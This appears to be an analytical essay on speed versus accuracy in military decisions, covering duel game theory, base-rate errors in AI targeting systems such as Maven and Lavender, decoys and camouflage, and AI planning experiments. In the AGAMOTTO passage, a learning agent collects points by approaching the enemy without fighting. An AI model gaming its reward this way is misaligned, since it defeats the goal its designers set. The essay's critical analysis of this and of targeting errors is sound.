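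These calculations assume that both players know both accuracies, and HKUST's notes call measuring them the real challenge. Suppose Blue and Red are equally good, but Blue thinks Red's accuracy is 0.2 higher than it is. Blue then fires too early, at an accuracy of 0.4, and loses 0.2 on average. If Blue instead underrates Red by 0.2, it plans to fire at 0.6, but Red fires first at 0.5 and gains nothing from the mistake. Red would gain only if it knew about the mistake and waited until just before 0.6. Overrating the opponent is therefore the more dangerous error in this duel, because Blue does worse even if Red never learns of it.

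### Taking turns

Real organisations can often act only at certain points, such as the end of a development cycle. In *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions* (Ruffle and Volij, 2012), the players take turns, and a player should fire on the first turn when their own accuracy now and the opponent's accuracy next turn add up to more than 1. This can mean taking a poor shot. In one game, the second player has a 35% chance of hitting on turn 8, and the first player will have a 72% chance on turn 9. Waiting would leave the second player with a 28% chance of winning, so the 35% shot is better.

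Ruffle and Volij had 288 students play eight series of such duels for money. Their play did not consistently match the solution, and the results of the last four series were much like those of all eight. The feedback was misleading because a player could choose the right turn and miss, or choose badly and win. An Open Yale Courses lecture that stages a duel in class names two biases, overconfidence and overvaluing being proactive, either of which could lead someone to fire too early.

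The side with the faster cycle can also be at a disadvantage when each side can act only on its turn. *A Versatile Stochastic Duel Game* (Kim, 2020) uses invented numbers to model Samsung and Apple each deciding when to launch a phone. Samsung can launch now or every six months after that, while Apple can launch in five months and every four months after that. In the model, the critical moment comes just before month 18. Apple must choose between month 17, which is slightly too early, and month 21. Samsung gets the better launch date despite its slower cycle, because one of its turns happens to fall at month 18.

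### The silent duel

Blackwell then imagined silent guns, so that a player who has not been hit cannot tell whether the opponent has already fired and missed. Rivals of a company that is developing a product in secret are in much the same position. Alpern and Howard interpret the silent duel as a research tournament in which entrants choose how hard a problem to attempt without seeing what the others have tried.

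Suppose two equal players each have accuracy t at time t. If Blue always fires at 0.5, Red can fire just before and hit half the time. When Red misses, Blue still fires at 0.5 as planned and hits half the time, so Blue's expected result is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Red can exploit any predictable firing time in this way except a very early one, which loses anyway because Blue's aim is poor. Blue therefore has to choose its time at random.

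Ha looks for a way to randomize the firing time so that the opponent's expected result is the same whenever they fire. The solution is to fire at a time t between 1/3 and 1, with probability density 1/(4t³), so 62.5% of shots come before t = 0.5 and only 7% after t = 0.8. The average accuracy of a shot is exactly 50%.

That average explains why firing can start at 1/3. A player who fires at that point hits one time in three. When the shot misses, the opponent's later shot hits only half the time, so the expected result is 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. In the noisy duel, the opponent would hear the miss and always hit in return, so the same early shot would lose 1/3 on average. Because a miss is less dangerous in the silent duel, some shots come earlier than in the noisy one, though others come later.

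### When reaction time alone decides

So far the players have started too far apart to hit anything. If they can already shoot well when they meet, they have no reason to wait. Two equal players who start with 90% accuracy are well past the point where their accuracies add up to 1, and whoever fires first in a noisy duel wins 90% of the time. If both start with 30% accuracy, a player who fires at once wins only 30% of the time. Ha finds the same threshold in the silent duel between equal players, where both should fire immediately if they start with more than 50% accuracy.

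Moving first is an advantage when both sides can already act accurately, as when trading firms race to trade at the same outdated price. When accuracy is lower, the faster side does better to use the time it has saved to improve its accuracy.

### Cheap shots

The duel allows each side one shot and makes a miss fatal. Norman Dalkey, a RAND researcher, warned that conclusions from simplified military games were only hypotheses for further testing. In *Games and Simulations* (1964), he recalled that RAND's early enthusiasm for game theory faded partly because games with interesting military content were too hard to solve.

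Some variations are easy to solve, however. An online notebook that is also called *Duel* gives equally accurate players m and n shots, with both numbers known to both sides. If Blue has two shots and Red has one, a first miss by Blue leaves an ordinary equal duel. The right moment for the first shot is then when Blue's chance of winning is the same whoever fires:

x + ½(1 − x) = 1 − x

This gives x = 1/3, and Blue wins two-thirds of the time. In general, the first shot comes when accuracy reaches 1/(m + n), and the side with m shots wins with probability m/(m + n).

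Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires intermittently. If the bomber had nine bursts and the two were equally accurate, the notebook's rule would put the first shot at 10% accuracy and give the bomber a 90% chance of winning. If both had ten bursts, the first shot would come at 5% accuracy and neither would have an advantage. So when shots are plentiful, it makes sense to fire early despite poor aim, and throughput starts to matter more than the quality of any one shot. This holds only if a miss wastes ammunition but does no other harm, such as giving away the shooter's position or hitting bystanders.

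### Strikes that prevent a reply

Even an attack that misses its main target may weaken the response. Suppose that after a miss the opponent's best reply succeeds with probability r, rather than with certainty. Putting r into Yanovskaya's payoff formula for two equal players gives a firing point of

r/(1 + r)

If the enemy is certain to strike back successfully after a miss, attacking becomes worthwhile at the usual 50% accuracy. An air force might attack an enemy airfield and miss the parked aircraft, but crater the runway so badly that the enemy has only a 25% chance of striking back successfully. Attacking then becomes worthwhile at 20% accuracy. If a first strike always prevents a reply, waiting has no benefit, and the side that can act sooner should do so.

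The advantage disappears if a hit does not stop the opponent from replying. Shots take time to arrive, a delay that Quade analysed at RAND in *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero* (1949). An opponent who sees a missile coming may therefore launch before it lands. If that reply cannot miss, even a perfect first shot earns only a draw under the duel's scoring.

Dalkey also objected to that scoring. Wars, unlike individual battles, are generally not zero-sum, and in a nuclear war both sides can lose disastrously, which is much worse than a draw. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players might still attack because each fears that the other will.

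### When there may be no attacker

The notebook also covers duels in which some guns may hold blanks. Neither player knows which guns hold bullets, and if no bullet hits, they fight hand to hand with equal chances. The right moment to fire moves from 50% accuracy to 67% if each gun has a one in two chance of holding a bullet, and to 91% if the chance is one in ten. Waiting is less dangerous when the opponent may be unarmed, so this uncertainty delays shots, whereas not knowing whether the opponent had fired brought some forward.

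Even this version counts shooting an unarmed opponent as a win. An air-defence crew watching an unidentified aircraft cannot count every shootdown as a win, because the aircraft may be an airliner. Bellman, Blackwell and Lasalle's *Application of Theory of Games to Identification of Friend and Foe* (1949) treated telling friend from foe as a separate game.

Suppose the crew always hit what they fire at, and an attacker they leave alone always hits them. Shooting down an attacker changes the crew's result from −1 to +1, an improvement of 2. If shooting down an airliner is as bad as being hit, it changes the result from 0 to −1. The crew should then fire only if the chance that the aircraft is an attacker is above one in three. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as being hit, that chance must be above 83%. A faster or more accurate missile would not help the crew decide, because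 they don't know what the aircraft is.

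## Identifying targets: error rates, rare events and volume

Air-defence crews have to tell attackers from airliners, and armies face the same identification problem with every vehicle, building and person their sensors pick up. Their analysts can't look at everything. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Maxar executive's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from the company's commercial satellites. Software now does much of the first sorting, and the value of its speed depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

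### From sensor data to a list of candidates

To train a computer-vision system to find tanks, people mark the tanks in thousands of images, and a program adjusts the system until its output matches their labels. One algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven. The system then scores how closely each part of a new image resembles what it learned, and reports everything above a threshold that its operators choose. Maven displays a yellow box around each reported object, which an analyst can confirm or reject.

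The objects that analysts look for in satellite images are tiny, and their owners often try to hide them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth described the difficulty in an interview with The Cipher Brief while he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery models. He said a face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view, while the object an analyst wants fills about 0.02% of a satellite image.

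Software can also score people, using records instead of images. It compares an intelligence service's information about each person with its information about confirmed fighters, and people with high scores go on a list. With either kind of system, lowering the score threshold adds both real targets and mistakes.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that it flags by mistake. To judge how far to trust a flag, an officer needs the precision, which is the share of flagged objects that really are targets. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common targets are among everything examined.

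Take an invented system with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and let it examine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged vehicles, only 90 are launchers, so the precision is 15%. With base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

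The same system gives very different lists in different places.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Targets flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

This is why planners may tolerate a mediocre detector at sea that they would not accept in a city. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says people have told her that if civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, nearly everything still there is hostile, so the software only needs to detect that something is present. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the civilians having actually left.

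When targets are rare, a better hit rate barely improves precision. In the launcher example, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% lifts precision from 15% to 17%. To reach 90% precision, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

A second sensor can make it much more likely that a flagged vehicle is a launcher. As in Wald's test, each flag multiplies the odds by h/f, which is 18 here. One flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99. If an independent sensor of the same quality also flags the vehicle, they rise to about 3.3:1, or a 77% probability. But both sensors now have to notice a launcher, so the combined hit rate drops to 81%. Whitworth wants overlapping sources so that a positive identification does not rest on just one.

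Accuracy, the figure officials and journalists quote most, can hide all of this. The invented system classifies 95% of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would classify 99% correctly.

### What volume does to errors

Suppose the system examines 100,000 vehicles a day instead of 10,000, with the same proportion of launchers and the same error rates. It finds 900 launchers a day instead of 90, and false alarms rise from 495 to 4,950.

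Whether this is an improvement depends on how the flags are checked. An analyst team that spends two minutes on each of 585 flags needs 19.5 hours. If the same team must check 5,850 flags in that time, it has 12 seconds for each. Faster flagging then makes the checking worse, unless the army also hires ten times as many analysts or finds a quicker check that is just as good.

Precision may also fall, because staffs tend to search the most likely places first. If the additional 90,000 vehicles include only 200 launchers, the system flags 270 launchers and about 4,985 other vehicles in total, and precision drops to 5%.

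The US Army has a goal in this range. Its leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, Whitworth said in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Even at 99% accuracy, they would make ten mistakes an hour.

More volume can even slow the machines, so that throughput rises but latency gets worse. In Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024), Whitworth said that Maven had far more models and detections than before but still had the computing power of 2017, and was already starting to slow down.

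### Maven and its measured accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then built the interface that became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it further through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in late 2020, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

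Since the Pentagon divided Project Maven in 2022, the name "Maven" has covered two things that are easy to confuse. NGA Maven is the set of vision models that find objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the wider platform that receives those detections, and it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. According to CSIS, a user can select a detected target on the platform's map, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Published accuracy figures are for the vision models, while most of the impressive speed figures are for the platform.

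In the exercises, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models have since raised capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. She explained to Bateman that the models speed up the steps after targets are found in the imagery, but don't find the targets themselves. US forces used the system in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and by September it had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

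Low precision soon led analysts to stop using early vision models in a trial in Somalia, which Manson describes in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software judged each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it picked up everything. After a specialist worked alongside the analysts to tune it, the software found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, which won over some of the doubters.

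A detection that humans missed is only useful if someone then interprets it correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost his right arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly labelled the vehicle, and the error came in interpreting the detection, the step Boyd called orientation.

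Shabibi also reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. This is weak evidence against the software because policy changes contributed to the rise, as Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* points out, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

The best-known accuracy figures are from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and under 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures. They don't separate misses from false alarms, so they don't show how many of Maven's flags were wrong.

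They also don't show that humans would have found more. If both numbers are hit rates, software that examines everything finds more targets than analysts who examine less than about 71% of the material, because 0.84 × 0.71 is roughly 0.60. The analysts probably examined far less than that, given how much footage went unwatched before 2017. Because of the 24-point gap, though, the extra finds come with more misidentifications per object, and someone has to catch them.

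Performance also depended on where the system was used, so a test score from one place is a poor guide to performance in another. The review of Manson's book gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan, where people stood out against dusty ground, and 30% in the Philippines, where they walked in front of green jungle. Snow and tanks with their turrets blown off caused similar problems in Ukraine in 2022.

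A system's confidence score may not show when it is wrong. Livingstone recounts that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90% confidence. The general responsible said it had been trained on the wrong data. An officer who relied on that score to skip checks would have skipped the ones needed to catch its errors.

All these figures describe old models. Current ones are probably better, but there is little public evidence for that. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed" human performance among the program's achievements, but gives no number. When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth about progress, he gave a figure for latency, an 80% improvement. A newer accuracy figure is most likely to be in the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence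 Agency’s Integration of Maven*, which two inspectors general completed in February 2026. That report is classified, and the OIG has no redacted version.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed claims about AI that lists people as targets come from Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) also reported their accounts. The officers described Lavender as a system for finding junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Four of the officers said that at one stage it listed as many as 37,000 men. A related tool, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggested buildings as targets.

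By these accounts, the army approved Lavender for wide use after the intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90% correct. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each name and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the passage that Longreads (2024) excerpts, the check on each name was mostly to confirm that the target was male.

If the sample came from the flagged names, 90% was the system's precision, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Gaza has roughly two million people, so a false-alarm rate under 0.2%, which would be good for many detection systems, would have been enough to produce that many errors. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

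The 90% also depends on what counted as correct. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, fewer than the number of names on the list, although Islamic Jihad members may account for some of the difference. One officer said the total "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that under broader definitions the machine brought up police and civil defence workers. Fortune also reports that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers. A sample check using a broad definition would count a policeman on the list as correct, even though he would be an error under a narrow one.

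People decided to accept the remaining errors. An officer who defended the method told Abraham that nobody wanted to invest time and manpower in a junior militant, so they were willing to accept the margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it. In the terms of the stopping problem, they put a low penalty on a wrong strike and a high one on delay, and those penalties determined how much evidence they required before striking.

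The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack, and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the underlying sources independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on each strike.

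The two sides are partly describing different things, the IDF its rules and the officers what they did under pressure for more targets. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long anyone spent on it, and the IDF gives no error rate or checking time of its own. The officers are six anonymous witnesses whose claims Fortune said it could not verify. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The scale is therefore better established than the 10% error rate or the 20-second checking time.

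### Attacking accuracy

An opponent who can't match the speed of a targeting system can try to make it less accurate. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He still thinks it works well in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His figure is an impression, not a test result, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to understate what they can do.

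Camouflage lowers the hit rate, and decoys add false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, camouflage might halve the hit rate, or the enemy might add 200 decoys that the system flags as readily as real launchers.

| Enemy measure | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Camouflage | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| 200 decoys | 90 | 675 | 12% |
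| Both | 45 | 675 | 6% |

The decoys in this table are fewer than the ordinary false alarms but harder to remove. A competent analyst who looks again will reject most ordinary false alarms, such as a lorry that resembles a launcher from above, but decoys are designed to survive a second look. If reviewers reject all 495 ordinary false alarms and none of the decoys, 270 objects remain, and 180 of them (two-thirds) are fake. A force that fires at all 270 wastes 180 shots, and a faster cycle only makes it use up its ammunition sooner.

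False data can defeat the second sensor too. If the enemy puts a transmitter next to a dummy launcher, the image and the radio signal agree. A system that treats them as independent then multiplies the odds that the launcher is real by 18 twice, although both readings come from the same deception. More sensors help only to the extent that fooling them all at once is hard or expensive for the enemy.

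Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, offer a framework for this kind of contest. They map attacks onto each step of the OODA loop and propose to judge them by how much they delay the opponent's decisions and increase its errors. The attacker's tools include spoofed and deceptive sources. Some effects, such as a misperception or a hesitation, appear within minutes or days, while others build up over weeks to years as the opponent's trust in its sources shifts. The framework's case study is hypothetical, and it has not yet been used to measure anything. It is also about human minds, so applying it to machine detection is an extension.

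It is still a useful extension because it shows that deception can also give an advantage in speed. A staff that learns of the decoys can either check every flag more carefully, which slows its decisions, or carry on as before and hit more decoys. If the false alarms continue long enough, operators may stop trusting the system altogether, as the analysts in Somalia did even though no enemy was deceiving them.

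The defender's main answer is to retrain. Manson told Bateman that when Maven's models failed on Ukrainian snow and Russian armour in 2022, the American team gathered new satellite images and had companies improve the algorithms overnight, until they began to find the tanks in the column heading for Kyiv. Speed did produce accuracy here, but it was speed in noticing that the models were wrong and collecting new examples. A well-hidden launcher provides far fewer examples than a column of tanks on a road, and its crew can change the netting before the next training run.

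## Planning: faster options and the stages that stay slow

Once a staff has identified a target, it has to decide what to do about it and with which forces. AI's largest reported speed gains come from this step, where software has drafted in seconds plans that take people a quarter of an hour. In one US Air Force experiment, the best software's plans were also workable more often than the staff's, which suggests that faster planning need not be less accurate. But slow stages before and after planning in the decision cycle limit how much a faster plan can help.

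### What a course of action contains

Destroying a single radar may require a bomber with the right missile, a tanker to refuel it, another aircraft to jam the air defences, and a route and schedule for each. There are usually several ways to do it. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, describing a bomber with several possible approaches, each with its own risks and its own need for refuelling, surveillance and cyber support.

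Five routes, four weapons, three tankers and four kinds of support make 240 combinations, more than a staff can compare in a few minutes. Software can list them all, discard those that break a limit on fuel, range or time, and rank the rest by score. The scores depend on data about each weapon. Two missiles that each destroy the radar 70% of the time will together destroy it 91% of the time if their failures are independent, and the program can weigh that gain against the cost of the second missile.

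The ranking is only as good as the limits and probabilities it is based on. If nobody has entered the fact that cloud can block an infrared sensor's view, the program will rank infrared-guided weapons as highly on a cloudy day as on a clear one.

### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested planning software in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a team of Air Force programmers write software for one narrow task. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try it in a simulated battle.

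Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first experiment, held in April 2025. Four companies and the Air Force team worked with American and Canadian battle managers, who had to work out which actions towards a given object were possible, permissible and desirable. The battle managers did this first without the software, then with it in similar scenarios. With the software, their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Because the run without software came first, some of the gain in speed may come from practice, but practice alone is unlikely to account for a sevenfold change.

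In DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team wrote tools to choose the best available weapon system for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The outlet calculated a 400-fold gain, but that is the gain in options produced per second, and the time taken fell only 120-fold.

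Other participants gave different figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund says the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, and an airman recalls that the task took about ten minutes without them. The published accounts don't explain why the figures differ. They may describe different tasks, or the timing may have ended at different points, but a range from 16 to 400 is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

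The accounts also differ on accuracy. The official one, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rates the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud.

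Both statements can be true. Staff also make unworkable plans, though the official account gives no error rate for them. According to that account, changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of one company's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so the company's software was wrong about three times in ten. At that rate, ten plans would still include about seven good ones, more than the staff's three plans. But it is hard to tell which seven are good, because the errors Claude described were subtle and take expertise to catch.

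Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so the software's ranking determines which ones a person considers.

### Finding a plan that works

Suppose an officer takes two minutes to check a plan, always spots a bad one, and works down the list until a plan passes. If 70% of the plans are valid, the officer checks 1.4 plans on average, which takes just under three minutes. Staff plans need the same check. If they are as likely to be valid, the software cuts the total time from about 19 minutes to 3, a sixfold gain rather than a 120-fold one.

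Making the software even faster would save at most eight seconds, while raising the share of valid plans from 70% to 97% would save 48 seconds. Once software can draft plans almost instantly, improving their accuracy is the main way to save more time.

This calculation assumes that plans fail independently. If the software ignores cloud cover, all ten plans may fail for the same reason. The officer then spends 20 minutes rejecting them before the staff starts again by hand.

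### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025, the task was to produce complete courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team provided the AI tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

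The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its published account omits the scoring rules, the number of plans, and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. "Viable" means only that forces could carry out the plan. Nobody tested whether the plans would have beaten an enemy trying to disrupt them.

The 97% is the best tool's score, and choosing the top scorer after a trial tends to overstate how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 20 independent plans from each, there would be a 74% chance that at least one tool scored 95% or higher. Luck like this wouldn't explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but the winner might well do worse in a second trial. The Air Force gave no scores for the other tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation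 to build on.

Ohlund also said the machines were "up to 90% faster", which doesn't match the times. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, while a plan in under a minute is a cut of about 95%. The claim is also weakened by "up to", which gives the best case but not the typical one.

The test conditions favoured the machines. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including spreadsheets of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company with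 the 97% tool had also reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software, and the minute does not include the time this took.

Weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, played a limited part. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully model it, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that the tools could now handle cloud. The tools also did not have to judge whether the briefing was true. In Boyd's terms, the experiment tested the decide step and largely took orientation as given.

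On unfamiliar problems with a lot of data and little time, at least one tool beat the staff on both speed and validity. The published figures don't show how experienced planners would have done on problems they knew well.

### Learning a plan from scratch

The DASH tools could choose among known aircraft and weapons, but an infantry squad leader has to work out how to get through a particular village against a particular enemy, with no list of options to choose from. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports early results from a US Army project on this problem. AGAMOTTO copies the leader's map, troops and expected enemy into a combat simulator, which it can use in two ways.

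The simpler use is to simulate a plan the leader has already made. This worked for a squad of about ten soldiers following a set route through a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. Leaders could use the simulation to estimate how long a move will take and at what range shooting may start, although the simulated soldiers cannot scout ahead or take cover in buildings.

The other use is to have the software find a plan itself through reinforcement learning. It tries actions in the simulator, receives points for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. It gained 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if its own squad was destroyed, and it gained or lost smaller amounts for individual casualties. It also gained 0.002 points for each decision that brought its squad closer to the enemy. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the time small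 units have to plan, and used a desktop computer that cost $4,000 to $5,000.

All five versions of the software finished in time, taking between 2.6 and 3.8 hours, but none learned to accomplish the mission. The three with the highest scores killed no enemies and lost no soldiers, so their points most likely came from moving closer without fighting. Corbett thinks the software settled too early on behaviour that was better than similar alternatives but far from the best. More time would probably not have helped, because the scores had levelled off.

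Corbett proposes starting the search from the leader's own plan, which should at least point the software towards the objective, but has not yet tested this. A study of whether the tool saves leaders time is also still to come. The failure shows that software can finish well before a deadline without producing anything useful. However, it involved one learning method on one inexpensive computer, so it does not establish a limit on AI planning in general.

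### How much a faster stage can help

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the parts of a program which stay slow limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a decision cycle whose stages follow one another. If a stage takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

total speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

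If planning takes half of the cycle and becomes 400 times faster, the whole cycle becomes just under twice as fast. Even instant planning would only double the cycle's speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The steps surely differ in length, but if they all took equally long, doing one of them instantly would save 8% of the time. Approval can take far longer than planning. For the highest-level targets, it can take days or weeks, according to Defense One (2023). If approval takes three days, cutting planning from 16 minutes to eight seconds shortens the combined time by 0.4%.

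In May 2026 the Air Force tested AI on a longer part of the process. It linked three AI functions from different companies that in turn identified objects, matched them with available forces, and generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says that a week earlier the team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the software it completed five or six in the same time. That is about ten minutes per tasking. The gain is much closer to the sixfold gain in the checking example than to 400-fold, though this is one officer's impression and a week's practice may account for some of the improvement.

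The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported on the experiment. The Air Force's account of a later DASH, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity. In it, Ohlund says that the future "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and that the experiments now include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test orientation more than DASH 3 did, but they will also be harder to score.

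### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

American staffs plan most air strikes through the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights. It takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the cycle's stages in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

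| Stage | Hours before the first flights | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | 24 hours |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | 30 hours |
| Writing and sending the order | 18 to 12 | 6 hours |
| From the order to the first flights | 12 to 0 | 12 hours |

The times are notional. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, the process is iterative in practice, and staffs sometimes carry out stages in parallel. Each order covers one day of flights, so a headquarters prepares several at once. Throughput can therefore be high, with hundreds of targets per order, but new guidance still takes three or four days to lead to a strike.

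The best candidate for automation is allocation, the part of the third stage in which planners divide aircraft, crews and tankers among all the missions. Delivery companies solve similar scheduling problems every day, though not under enemy attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate from a 2005 Air Force study that allocation takes 12 to 18 hours. They expect software to cut this to a few hours, most of which people would spend reviewing and revising the result.

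The table below applies Amdahl's law to allocation, assuming no other work happens at the same time. The 400-fold figure comes from DASH 2, which tested a different task.

| Change | Hours from guidance to first flights | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1 |
| 12-hour allocation becomes 4 times faster | 63 | 1.14 |
| 12-hour allocation becomes 400 times faster | 60 | 1.20 |
| 18-hour allocation becomes 400 times faster | 54 | 1.33 |
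| The second, third and fourth stages take no time | 24 | 3 |

Making a 12-hour task four times faster saves nine hours, and making it 400 times faster saves only about three more. A tool a hundred times faster than a rival's may therefore offer the headquarters very little extra benefit.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that AI could accelerate steps that take up 60 of the 72 hours in the air tasking cycle. That figure adds the lengths of the three middle stages, but two of them overlap by 12 hours, so together they span only 48. Even if software did all of that work instantly, 24 hours would remain. The researchers don't expect it to, and they leave choosing weapons and planning individual missions to experienced people because AI tools are unlikely to do these tasks reliably. The system they propose does not exist yet, so the expected savings are estimates.

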